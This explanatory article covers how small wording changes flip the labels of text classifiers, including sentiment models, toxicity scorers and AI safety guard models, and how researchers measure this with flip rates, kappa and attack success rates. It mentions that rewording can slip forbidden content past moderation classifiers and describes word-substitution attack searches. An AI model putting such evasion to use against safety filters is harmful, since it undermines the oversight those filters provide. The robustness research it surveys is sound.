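# How minor changes of wording alter the decisions of text classifiers

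## What does it mean for a classifier to be sensitive to phrasing?

A text classifier is a computer program that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "safe" or "unsafe" for a message to a chatbot. It computes the label from the words, so changing a word can change the label even where a reader would see no reason for it. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, using BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that had been trained further on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. The model correctly labelled the review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as "negative". Changing only "film" to "films" changed the label to "positive".

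A classifier flips when it assigns different labels to a text and its rewording. The more often it flips on rewordings that should not change the label, the more sensitive it is to phrasing.

### From text to score to label

Most classifiers compute a number first and derive the label from it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, explain the steps with logistic regression, one of the simplest methods. The program turns the text into a few numbers called features, for instance how many words from a list of positive words it contains. Each feature x has a weight w, which the program has learned from examples with known labels. A positive weight counts towards the label and a negative weight against it. The program multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

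z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The sum z can be any number. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts it to a number between 0 and 1, which the classifier treats as the probability that the review is positive. If this probability is above the threshold, here 0.5, the classifier labels the review positive. Otherwise, it labels the review negative.

Jurafsky and Martin's worked example is a mixed review of something hokey and second-rate that the reviewer nevertheless enjoyed. It contains three positive words, two negative words, one "no", three pronouns such as "I" and "you", and no exclamation mark. The sixth feature is the logarithm of the review's length, 4.19. With the textbook's weights the sum is

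7.5 − 10 − 1.2 + 1.5 + 0 + 2.93 + 0.1 = 0.83

and σ(0.83) is 0.70, so the review is positive.

The same arithmetic shows how rewording changes the score. If the reviewer had written "hardly any surprises" instead of "virtually no surprises", the feature for "no" would drop to zero, z would rise by 1.2, and the probability would go from 0.70 to 0.88. The label would stay "positive". If the reviewer had instead kept "no" but replaced "great" with an equally warm word that isn't on the program's list, the count of positive words would fall from three to two, z would fall by 2.5, and the probability would drop to 0.16. The label would become "negative", although the reviewer's opinion is the same. Someone who sees only the labels would notice the effect of replacing "great", but not that replacing "no" also changed the score.

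Newer classifiers use a neural network instead of hand-made features, but the last steps are much the same. BERT converts the whole text into a long list of numbers, and a small final layer converts that list into one score per label. The classifier then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one and chooses the label with the highest probability. The numbers for each word depend on the words around it, so no word has a fixed weight to look up, and nobody can trace the flip from "film" to "films" by hand as they can in the textbook example.

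### What hangs on the label

Whoever runs the classifier can choose a threshold other than 0.5, and the choice affects the people who write the texts. Google's Perspective API, a well-known example, is a free service that gives comments a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. It suggests that publishers use the score to give commenters feedback, help moderators or let readers filter what they see. The service will shut down on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

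Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a help page for an older version of a comment system for publishers, describes one use of the score. By default, if a comment scores above 0.8, the system warns the commenter and offers a chance to revise it. If the revised comment scores below 0.8, it appears normally; if it still scores above 0.8, it goes to a moderator. If one wording of a remark scored 0.82 and another 0.78, only the first would trigger the warning. Researchers who use Perspective have generally set the threshold between 0.5 and 0.7, so a comment scoring 0.75 would count as toxic in their studies but acceptable under Coral's default.

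OpenAI offers developers a similar free service. It returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for categories such as harassment, self-harm and violence, as OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) explains. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, suggests filtering flagged content, sending it for review or acting against the account that submitted it. Companies also use classifiers called guard models to mark the inputs or outputs of their own language models as safe or unsafe.

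In all of these uses, people treat the label as a judgement about what somebody said. If it also depends on how they said it, two people who post the same opinion may receive different treatment, and anyone who wants to get forbidden content past the classifier can try rewording it. Researchers who use a classifier to count toxic posts may partly be measuring writing style.

### Fine-tuned and prompted classifiers

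There are two common ways to turn a language model into a classifier, and they leave different things open to rewording.

A fine-tuned classifier, such as the BERT film-review classifier, starts as a language model pretrained on a large body of text, from which it has learned general patterns of language. Its developers then train it further on labelled examples of a single task. Developers of a safety classifier usually write a policy and label thousands of texts according to it, but the model is never shown the policy itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier has to learn the policy indirectly, from what the "unsafe" examples have in common and how they differ from the "safe" ones. If the policy changes, the developers have to retrain the classifier.

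A prompted classifier is a general language model that is given a written instruction and a text to classify, with no further training for the task. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) gives a typical instruction: "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text and classify it as 'positive' or 'negative'". The text follows, and the model's reply is the label. A user can change the task in a minute by typing a new instruction.

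A prompted classifier often doesn't show its user a score, but the underlying language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin point out that this is itself a form of classification, with each word of the vocabulary as a class. The model may have given "positive" a much higher probability than "negative" or only a slightly higher one, and a user who sees only the reply "positive" can't tell which.

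Some systems fall between the two types. Like a prompted classifier, the gpt-oss-safeguard models take a written policy and a text as input, but OpenAI fine-tuned them for this kind of work. They also write out a chain of reasoning before giving a verdict.

### Keeping the meaning and keeping the label

A paraphrase expresses the meaning of a text in different words. Morris and colleagues observe that two slightly different pictures can look exactly alike to a person, but a person can always tell two different texts apart. Whether a rewording preserves meaning therefore depends on whether readers judge that it says the same thing as the original.

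A change is label-preserving if the correct label stays the same, even if the full meaning does not. In the review of the Philip Glass film, changing "film" to "films" does, strictly speaking, alter the meaning, since the plural tells the reader to skip more than one. But the review is still negative, so the classifier is wrong to change its label.

Rewording a text without changing its meaning usually leaves its correct label unchanged. Morris and colleagues give an exception, the task of sorting passages into Modern English and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with its old synonym "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a passage but can change the correct label, in which case the classifier should change its answer too. The same could happen in any task that concerns how a text is written, such as identifying its author.

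The opposite case is common as well. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a survey, notes that an edit which alters the meaning may either keep the correct label or change it. All four combinations occur:

| | Correct label stays the same | Correct label changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Meaning stays the same** | "What is the matter?" becomes "What's the matter?" (task: sentiment) | "why" becomes "wherefore" (task: is this modern English?) |
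| **Meaning changes** | "The cast is great" becomes "The music is great" (task: sentiment) | "I love pizza" becomes "I hate pizza" (task: sentiment) |

Every cell has to include the task because whether an edit preserves the correct label depends on the task. In an example from *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022), inserting random words into a news story generally leaves its topic unchanged, but it changes the correct label if the task is to judge whether the sentences are grammatical.

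Programs that reword text automatically can change its meaning by mistake. *TCAB* (2022), which presents a large collection of texts altered by such programs, includes a case where "amateurish" became "enthusiastic". This changed the sentiment from negative to positive, so a classifier that changed its label made no mistake. How often test rewordings change the meaning affects how much one can conclude from any count of flipped labels, and researchers disagree about how often it happens.

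### Ordinary rewording and deliberate search

People often reword text with no classifier in mind, but they also reword it deliberately to get a different label. A classifier may handle one kind of rewording well and the other badly.

*Simpler becomes Harder* (2024) defines a deliberate attack on a classifier f. Given a text x with the label f(x), the attacker looks for an altered text x′ such that f(x′) ≠ f(x). The alteration should be small, leave the correct label unchanged, and seem natural to a human reader. The paper's own experiment takes simplified versions of texts from datasets made under human supervision and checks whether the classifier gives them the same label as the originals. It does not search for alterations that change the label.

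Morris and colleagues found the "films" example with a word-substitution search, a program that replaces words with near-synonyms until the label changes. Their program rejected substitutions that strayed too far from the original word or sentence or that introduced grammatical errors. The example is therefore good evidence that a harmless-looking wording can get the wrong label, but it doesn't show how often a reviewer would write such a wording by accident. If one rewording in a hundred changes the label, a person who rewords a sentence once will probably not see a change, while a program that tries several hundred rewordings has a good chance of finding one.

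In practice the distinction can be unclear. A commenter who rewords a comment after a warning from Coral's system is carrying out a very short search by hand, and may be trying to be more polite or only to get past the filter.

### Rewording the text and rewording the instruction

A prompted classifier takes two pieces of writing whose wording can vary, the text being classified and the instruction that goes with it. Different people usually control them. For example, a commenter writes the comment, and the site operator or a researcher writes the instruction.

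Rewording a comment can change the label of that comment, while a reworded instruction applies to every text the classifier handles. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* points out that if the new wording leads the model to misread the task, the model may fail on every text. The paper's examples include small changes, such as typing errors ("clahsify" for "classify") and opening with "Estimating the emotion" instead of "Evaluate the sentiment". *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also lists sensitivity to the phrasing of prompts separately from resistance to inputs deliberately manipulated to cause a failure.

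A fine-tuned classifier such as the BERT one has no instruction to reword. The nearest equivalent is the guidelines people followed when labelling the training examples, and the wording of those guidelines affected the labels before training began.

### Reacting to too much and reacting to too little

A low number of label changes is not enough to recommend a classifier, because a program that labels every review "positive" would never change its label and would still be useless. Some small edits should change the label, most obviously adding the word "not".

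*Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) names the two ways a classifier can fail when a text it labels correctly is edited. The classifier is fickle if its label changes but the correct label doesn't. It is obstinate if the correct label changes but the classifier keeps its original answer, a definition that *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) repeats. The "films" flip is a fickle error. Giving "I hate pizza" the same label as "I love pizza" would be an obstinate one.

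*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) is a set of tests built from small, controlled edits. A classifier passes if its answer changes when the correct label does and otherwise stays the same. One of the example sentences is "They were afraid of the robots". Adding "not" reverses its meaning, as does replacing "afraid" with "fearless". "Seldom afraid" reverses it only partly, and "not unafraid" roughly restores it. For the classification tasks, people labelled each edited text without knowing the original's label.

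The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether the classifier's decision should change. A classifier that ignored small differences would be right to treat "film" and "films" alike, which differ by one letter, but wrong to ignore an added "not", which is only three letters long. Testing for sensitivity therefore requires knowing the correct label of the reworded text as well as that of the original, and in most cases someone has to read the reworded text to determine its label.

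## How is the sensitivity measured?

Researchers measure a classifier's sensitivity to phrasing by collecting texts, rewording each one once or several times, running the classifier on every version and comparing the labels. They summarise the comparison in a single number, but they use several different measures, and the same classifier can look steady or unsteady depending on the measure.

### Counting flips

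The flip rate is the share of original-rewording pairs on which the label flips. If f(x) is the label of an original text and f(x′) the label of its rewording, then

flip rate = (number of pairs with f(x) ≠ f(x′)) / (number of pairs)

The calculation doesn't use the correct labels, so it also works on texts that nobody has labelled, as long as the rewordings are label-preserving.

The flip rate counts all flips equally, whether the new label is a mistake or corrects one. It also ignores how far the score moved. With a threshold of 0.5, a fall from 0.98 to 0.55 doesn't count as a flip, but a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 does. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), a study of guard models, therefore reports flips separately for originals with low, middle and high scores. A text in the middle group can flip after a tiny change in score, but one that starts above 0.75 has to fall by at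 least 0.25.

What they count is not pairs but sets. The set flip rate is the share of originals for which at least one of several rewordings flips the label:

set flip rate = (number of originals with at least one flip) / (number of originals)

Pinneri and Louizos call this the "label flip rate", so readers have to check the definition before comparing it with other figures. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) counts the sets of wordings that receive at least two different labels. This is the same measure under another name, because each set includes the original wording.

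A set flip rate depends on how many rewordings each set contains. Suppose each rewording flips the label 3% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that none of ten rewordings flips it is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, so the set flip rate is about 26%. With five rewordings it would be 14%, and with twenty, 46%, although the classifier is equally sensitive in all three cases. Rates from sets of different sizes therefore can't be compared directly. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) shows the effect in language models answering test questions. On every benchmark, the number of distinct answers grew as the number of paraphrases per question rose to five.

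In practice, flips are unlikely to be independent. A text whose score is close to the threshold may flip under most rewordings, and a text far from it under none. If every rewording flipped the same 3% of texts and no others, the set flip rate would stay at 3% regardless of the number of rewordings. If each rewording flipped a different 3%, ten rewordings would raise it to 30%. The flip rate would be 3% in both cases, so it is worth reporting the two measures together.

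### Comparing accuracy before and after

Researchers who have the correct labels often report the accuracy drop:

accuracy drop = accuracy on the originals − accuracy on the rewordings

Comparing a classifier's accuracy before and after rewording can hide most of the changes. Suppose that a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 texts correctly. After rewording, the labels on 50 texts go from right to wrong and those on 40 go from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only one percentage point, from 80% to 79%, although 90 texts, or 9%, were affected. These changes may matter to the people who wrote the texts, even if they don't matter to someone who only wants to know the classifier's overall accuracy.

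It helps to report changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right. In this example, rewording makes the classifier misclassify 50 of the 800 texts it had right (6%) and correctly classify 40 of the 200 it had wrong (20%).

Faghih and colleagues found a real case of this kind when they tested 13 language models on factual and mathematical questions. They compared the grade of each model's original answer with the most common grade across all wordings of the question. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B was right 16.9% of the time by either method, yet the two grades differed on 23% of the questions.

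Answers to factual questions were graded "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", and some of those differences were changes between the last two grades, which don't affect accuracy. On another set of factual questions, SimpleQA, the same model was right on 1.1% of the originals and 0.6% by majority, while 22% of the grades differed, so at most 1.7 of those 22 percentage points can involve a correct answer. A classifier with more than two labels can likewise switch from one wrong label to another without changing its accuracy. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) cites a similar objection by Chatterjee and colleagues that differences in accuracy between prompts can't distinguish a model that always makes the same mistake from one that makes a different mistake each time.

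If the correct labels are known, researchers can also count the texts that a classifier gets right in every wording and those it gets right in at least one. Faghih and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy lies between these two figures. Like the set flip rate, both figures depend on the number of wordings in the set, because each added wording can only lower the first and raise the second.

### Measuring a deliberate search

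For word-substitution searches and similar attacks, two measures are common:

attack success rate = (texts for which the search changes the label) / (texts attempted)

after-attack accuracy = (texts labelled correctly that the search fails to flip) / (all texts)

TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a help page for a software library that runs such searches, gives an example with 200 film reviews. The program in this example altered the spelling of words instead of replacing them, but the arithmetic is the same. The classifier labelled 157 reviews correctly, an accuracy of 78.5%. The program skipped the other 43, since their labels were already wrong, and attacked the 157. It changed the label of 128 and failed on 29. The attack success rate was therefore 128/157, or 81.5%, and the after-attack accuracy was 29/200, or 14.5%. When the program attacks only correctly labelled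 texts, as here, the two are linked:

after-attack accuracy = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Papers define attack success rate differently. *GenFighter* (2024) also divides by the number of attempted texts. *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2024) divides by all the texts in the sample, which for the film reviews would give 128/200, or 64%. *TextDecepter* (2020) subtracts the after-attack accuracy from the original accuracy, which also gives 64 percentage points. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) divides the number of wrong predictions by the number of altered texts. If the wrong predictions included the 43 reviews that were misclassified from the start, the result would be 171/200, or 85.5%.

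A success rate also doesn't measure how many queries or word changes the program needed. In the film-review example, it queried the classifier about 33 times per successful attack and altered 15.5% of the words. A program that can make more attempts or change more words will usually succeed more often, and some researchers limit the search to a single word. The success rate doesn't show whether the altered texts keep their original meaning, either.

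### Paraphrastic consistency

A model may get a problem wrong because it can't solve the problem or because of how the problem is worded. *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) proposes paraphrastic consistency as a measure to help separate these causes. It is the probability that a model answers two paraphrases of the same problem either both correctly or both incorrectly.

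Let θ be the share of paraphrases of one problem that the model gets right. If someone picks two of them at random, the model gets both right with probability θ² and both wrong with probability (1 − θ)². Writing C for the consistency and E for the average over all problems,

C = E[θ² + (1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2 × E[θ(1 − θ)]

If each correct answer counts as 1 and each wrong answer as 0, θ(1 − θ) is the variance of the results across paraphrases of the same problem. It is zero when the model gets every paraphrase right or every one wrong, and largest when it gets half right. Consistency is therefore one minus twice the average variance caused by phrasing.

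The total variance in correctness depends only on the model's overall accuracy A, and it has two parts:

A(1 − A) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ)

One part of the variance comes from phrasing, and the other comes from differences between problems, some of which are harder than others. Dividing the first part by the total gives the proportion of the variance due to phrasing.

A model can reach 80% accuracy on five problems, each with five paraphrases, in different ways. If it gets every version of four problems right and every version of the fifth wrong, its consistency is 1, and rephrasing a problem never changes the result. If it gets four of the five versions of every problem right, its consistency is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, the lowest possible at 80% accuracy, and all of the variance comes from phrasing. In general, the minimum consistency at accuracy A is 1 − 2A(1 − A), so a consistency of 0.7 is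 close to the minimum for a model with 80% accuracy but well above the minimum of 0.5 for one with 50%.

In a task with two labels, every change of label turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, so one minus the consistency is the flip rate between two randomly chosen paraphrases. With more labels, a model can also change from one wrong label to another, and two different wrong answers still count as consistent.

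To estimate the measure, Srikanth and colleagues built a dataset called ParaNLU from 1,000 existing reasoning problems with two possible answers each. In some, the model chooses which of two sentences better explains what happened between the start and end of a short story. In the others, it decides whether a new fact makes a statement more or less likely. For example, if a woman is throwing a bowling ball and the statement is that she is getting a strike, the fact that the ball fell in the gutter makes the statement less likely.

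Paid workers paraphrased the sentences, and one of the researchers checked every paraphrase and kept 7,782, about eight per problem. Three other people checked a sample of 100, and the four agreed well on which paraphrases were acceptable. A paraphrase had to preserve the correct label and fit the situation, but it didn't have to mean exactly the same thing. For example, "The man saved 10% with a coupon" was an acceptable paraphrase of "The man got a discount". Small differences in content may therefore explain some of the inconsistency.

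The researchers had deliberately mixed easy and hard problems, and corrected the results for this selection. RoBERTa, a fine-tuned classifier similar to BERT, had an accuracy of 78% to 88% on the paraphrases and a consistency of 86% to 92%, depending on the source of the problems. On one of the four sources, its accuracy was 84.6% and its consistency 90.1%. By the formulas above, its label there would differ between two random paraphrases of the same problem about one time in ten, and phrasing would account for about 38% of the variance in its correctness.

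A newer model, DeBERTa, did better than RoBERTa on all four original test sets but was less consistent on three of the four sources. Someone choosing between the two by test accuracy alone would have picked the one that was usually more sensitive to phrasing.

Srikanth and colleagues also tried 7,295 paraphrases that were written by language models and checked in the same way by one of the researchers. On three of the four sources, RoBERTa was more consistent on these than on the paraphrases written by people, which varied more in vocabulary and grammar. Measured consistency therefore also depends on who or what wrote the paraphrases, and tests that use only automatic ones may make a classifier look more consistent than it is.

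### Subtracting the classifier's own noise

A prompted classifier may label the same input differently on two runs, because language models often generate text partly at random. Developers can reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature, but some variation may remain even at zero. The repeat baseline is how often a classifier's label changes when it receives the same input twice.

Suppose that a classifier's label flips on 8% of reworded texts, and on 5% of texts when someone simply submits them again. Rewording then accounts for only three percentage points of the 8%. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, call this difference the excess flip rate:

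excess flip rate = flip rate − repeat baseline

They estimate the baseline by running each prompt three times and counting how many of the three possible pairs of answers disagree.

Subtracting the repeat baseline from the flip rate can make a noisy classifier look steadier than it is. For example, two classifiers might each have a preferred label for every text, and rewording might change that label on 10% of texts for both. Classifier A always gives its preferred label, so its repeat baseline is zero, its flip rate is 10%, and its excess flip rate is 10 points.

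Classifier B gives its preferred label only 80% of the time. Two runs on the same input disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, so its repeat baseline is 32%. On the 90% of texts where rewording leaves the preferred label alone, the flip rate is also 32%. On the other 10% it is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. The overall flip rate is

0.9 × 32% + 0.1 × 68% = 35.6%

and the excess is only 3.6 points. B seems less than half as sensitive as A, although rewording changed its preferred label just as often.

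The reason is that the noise already produces many disagreements, so rewording can add fewer. If a classifier labels a text "unsafe" with probability p in one wording and q in the other, the expected excess is (p − q)². On the affected texts, rewording moves the probability between 0 and 1 for A, which gives an excess of 1, and between 0.2 and 0.8 for B, which gives 0.6² = 0.36.

A small excess is therefore good evidence of steadiness only if the repeat baseline is also small. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) draws no conclusion from the difference when a model's labels match on less than 90% of identical repeats. Another remedy is to run each wording several times and compare the most frequent labels. This would show that rewording affects A and B equally.

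The repeat baseline can only show whether rewording has an effect beyond noise. To find out whether one particular change matters, such as changing a detail about the person in the text, researchers also have to compare it with ordinary paraphrasing. *Compared to What?* (2026) found 14 effects of such targeted changes that were statistically significant against the model's own noise. Twelve were no longer significant when compared with the effects of paraphrases. The two tests also used different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole difference.

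### A classifier that always gives the same answer

A program that labels every message "safe" has a flip rate, set flip rate, accuracy drop and attack success rate of zero, and a perfect paraphrastic consistency of 1. If 95% of the messages really are safe, its accuracy is 95% both before and after an attack.

A model can be consistent without being accurate. When Srikanth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 5% or less of the available examples, it gave the same answer to every problem, so it was highly consistent but right only about half the time. As they added examples, it became more accurate and less consistent. Pinneri and Louizos trained guard models to give all paraphrases of a text the average of their scores. The models then changed their decisions between paraphrases less often, but seemingly because their scores had moved towards "safe", and they became slightly less accurate.

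One protection is to include changes that should alter the label. Weng and colleagues do this by giving the model a stricter or more lenient policy, and the score of Otmakhova and colleagues also takes such changes into account. Another is to correct for chance. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, for which *AdversaBench* (2026) gives the formula

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Researchers mostly use Cohen's κ to compare the labels two people gave the same texts, but it can also compare a classifier's labels before and after rewording. The formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of texts with the same label both times, and pₑ is the share expected if the two sets of labels were unrelated but each label kept its overall frequency. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

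Suppose that a classifier marks 20 of 1,000 messages "unsafe" before rewording and 20 after, but only 10 of them are the same. Twenty labels have flipped, so the flip rate is 2%. By chance alone, the labels would agree on 0.98² + 0.02², or 96.08%, of the messages. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49. The classifier looks much less stable by this measure, which reflects the loss of half the original "unsafe" labels. A classifier with the same flip rate that marked half of all messages "unsafe" would have a kappa of 0.96.

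For a classifier that always answers "safe", both pₒ and pₑ are 1, so the formula gives 0/0 and the statistic is undefined. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports such cases as 0. Either way, the classifier no longer gets a perfect score.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of language models that grade text, recommends treating the chance-corrected figure, kappa (κ), as the main result. But κ becomes erratic when one label is very rare. If a classifier marked two messages in 1,000 "unsafe" before rewording and two different ones after, κ would be about zero even though 996 labels had stayed the same. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found this problem when comparing language models with human annotators. For some rare kinds of violation, κ was close to zero or negative despite high raw agreement, largely because of a few disagreements. It is safer to also report the flip rate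 and the number of texts that received the rare label.

The table lists what each measure counts. A measure marked "average" describes a typical rewording, and one marked "worst case" describes the worst rewording that the researchers or their program tried.

| Measure | What it counts | Needs correct labels? | Average or worst case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Pairs of original and rewording with different labels | No | Average |
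| Excess flip rate | Flips beyond those on identical repeats | No | Average |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement between labels before and after rewording, beyond chance | No | Average |
| Set flip rate | Originals that at least one rewording flips | No | Worst case within the set |
| Accuracy drop | Net loss of correct labels | Yes | Average |
| Accuracy on every wording | Texts labelled correctly in all versions | Yes | Worst case within the set |
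| Paraphrastic consistency | Pairs of paraphrases both answered correctly or both incorrectly | Yes | Average |
| Attack success rate | Attempted texts whose label the search changes | Usually, to select the texts | Worst case the search finds |
| After-attack accuracy | Texts labelled correctly that the search fails to flip | Yes | Worst case the search finds |

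## How often does ordinary rewording change the decision?

Most tests of ordinary rewording have found that classifiers change between 2% and 17% of their labels. The researchers did not search for wordings that would fool the classifier, so these figures are closer to what happens when people put things differently. The rate varies with the task, the kind of rewording and the model, and a few combinations are far outside this range.

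### Small edits to tweets

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software one ability at a time. Its invariance tests measure how often a classifier's answer changes after an edit that should not affect the label. The researchers edited tweets addressed to airlines and ran them through the paid sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and through BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on film reviews. The table gives the failure rates in percent.

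| Edit | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Exchange one neutral word for another ("the" becomes "our") | 9.4 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Change a person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Change a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Add a random link or username | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |

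In one tweet, the writer wanted an airline to be the first to fly to Cuba. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" should not affect the sentiment, but edits of this kind changed about a fifth of the labels from Google's sentiment classifier.

Labels changed at least as often as these figures indicate, because a changed label counted as a failure only if the probability also moved by more than 0.1. But Ribeiro and colleagues published a selection of tests with high failure rates, so a typical edit would probably change the label less often. The results date from 2019 and 2020, so they are weak evidence of how the same companies' current products behave.

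Most of these edits keep the correct label but change the meaning, as when a flight to Canada becomes a flight to Cuba. The paper comes closer to real rewording in another task, deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. When the researchers replaced words in the questions with synonyms, BERT failed on 13.1% of the pairs and RoBERTa on 12.7%.

### Rewording whole sentences

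People who reword a sentence usually change more than one word. Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, used a collection called PaRTE to test how such rewording affects textual entailment classifiers. These classifiers read two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decide whether the hypothesis is probably true if the premise is. For example, if security for a summit is expected to cost over $150 million, then more than $150 million will probably be spent on security.

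The researchers started from 2,400 existing premise-hypothesis pairs. A language model wrote three paraphrases of every sentence, 14,400 in all, and the researchers kept only the 2,449 whose word choice differed enough from the original. Paid workers then marked grammatical errors and rated from 0 to 100 how well each paraphrase kept the meaning. This left 1,350 paraphrases, from which the researchers built 1,178 test examples, each with an original pair and a reworded one. They removed 52 of these because a small shift in meaning could have changed the correct answer, leaving 1,126.

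Two of the five models tested had older designs. One averages the numbers that represent the individual words, ignoring their order, and it changed its prediction on 15.3% of the examples. The other, an LSTM, reads the words in sequence and changed its prediction on 16.7%. The three newer models changed fewer predictions, with RoBERTa at 8.0%, BERT at 9.5%, and GPT-3, used as a prompted classifier, at 10.1%.

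The gap between the older and newer models is hard to interpret, because the older models were right on only 52% to 54% of the original pairs. That is barely better than chance, and rewording may easily change the predictions of a classifier this inaccurate. GPT-3 was much more accurate than BERT (81% against 72%), but it changed its prediction on about seven more examples out of 1,126, a difference too small to show that either model was steadier.

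RoBERTa changed 90 of its predictions, but its accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 82.6%. About 52 right answers became wrong (5.5% of those originally right), and about 38 wrong answers became right (20.9% of those originally wrong). Wrong predictions were therefore almost four times as likely to change as right ones, so a flip is a useful warning that the original prediction may be mistaken.

Rewording more of the text also changed more predictions. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3 changed their predictions on 12% to 14% of the examples in which both the premise and the hypothesis were paraphrased, though there were only 122 such examples.

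Verma and colleagues call the models robust in their introduction because the predictions stay the same on the great majority of examples, but they write in their abstract that changes on 8% to 16% of examples leave room for improvement. Both descriptions fit the numbers, and which one matters depends on how the labels are used. Paraphrasing would have little effect on an estimate, made with RoBERTa, of how many pairs in a large collection are entailments. But for someone who needs the label of one particular sentence, there is about a one in twelve chance that another wording would have changed the answer. On ParaNLU, the paraphrased reasoning problems, the chance for RoBERTa was similar, about one in ten.

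### Which changes do the most damage?

PaRTE groups all paraphrases together, so it can't show whether a classifier has more trouble with, say, slang than with spelling mistakes. FLUKE tests such changes separately. Otmakhova and colleagues used GPT-4o to make 17 kinds of change to existing test texts and discarded any text that had changed more than expected.

Paid annotators then checked the texts in two stages. In the first, they rejected texts that weren't fluent or didn't contain the requested change. About 93% of the rewrites in casual English passed, but only half of the edits that replaced a simple word with a derived one, as in "killed" to "assassinated", did. In the second stage, annotators chose the correct label for each changed text, and the researchers dropped a text if the annotators found no clear answer. About 100 texts remained for each kind of change in each task.

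Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran 561,267 automatic tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The tests used 36 kinds of edit, most of which should have left the answer unchanged. On average, the models failed 18% of the tests. But when the researchers read 937 of the failures, they found that only about 60% were real mistakes by the model. If the same proportion held for all the failures, the true failure rate would be about 11%.

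FLUKE covers three tasks in which the classifier gives one of two labels to a text:

- **Sentiment:** is a sentence from a film review positive or negative?
- **Dialogue:** does the last line of a conversation contradict what came before?
- **Pronouns:** which of two people or things does a pronoun refer to?

A fourth task is to find and label the names in a text. The model labels parts of the text rather than the whole, so this isn't strictly text classification.

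The score, U, measures how often a change in the text makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. If oᵢ is 1 when the classifier labels original text i correctly and 0 when it doesn't, and mᵢ is the same for the modified text, then

U = (100 / N) × Σ |mᵢ − oᵢ|

where N is the number of texts. Otmakhova and colleagues count improvements as well as losses because a model that gets a text right only after rewording is still depending on how the text is written.

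In a task with two labels, U equals the flip rate as long as the correct label doesn't change. If an edit reverses the correct label, a classifier that labeled the original correctly fails if it keeps the same answer. An average over all 17 tests therefore mixes sensitivity to phrasing with failure to respond to a change of meaning.

The table first shows the seven tests that mostly keep the meaning, then three that alter it. The figures are U in percent, averaged over eight models.

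| Change | Sentiment | Dialogue | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Spelling mistake | 2.1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Capital letters | 2.5 | 3.1 | 7.6 |
| Old-fashioned word | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Casual English | 5.5 | 7.2 | 15.8 |
| Singlish | 6.5 | 11.1 | 15.8 |
| Active to passive voice | 6.8 | 6.6 | 26.2 |
| *Meaning altered:* evaluative word or phrase added | 14.1 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
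| *Meaning altered:* two people or things swapped | 5.7 | 13.7 | 21.9 |
| *Meaning altered:* negation | 19.1 | 30.0 | 24.4 |

The remaining seven tests are harder to sort. One replaces words with synonyms but also with idioms, broader or narrower terms, and invented words, as in "The bowl had a vibble".

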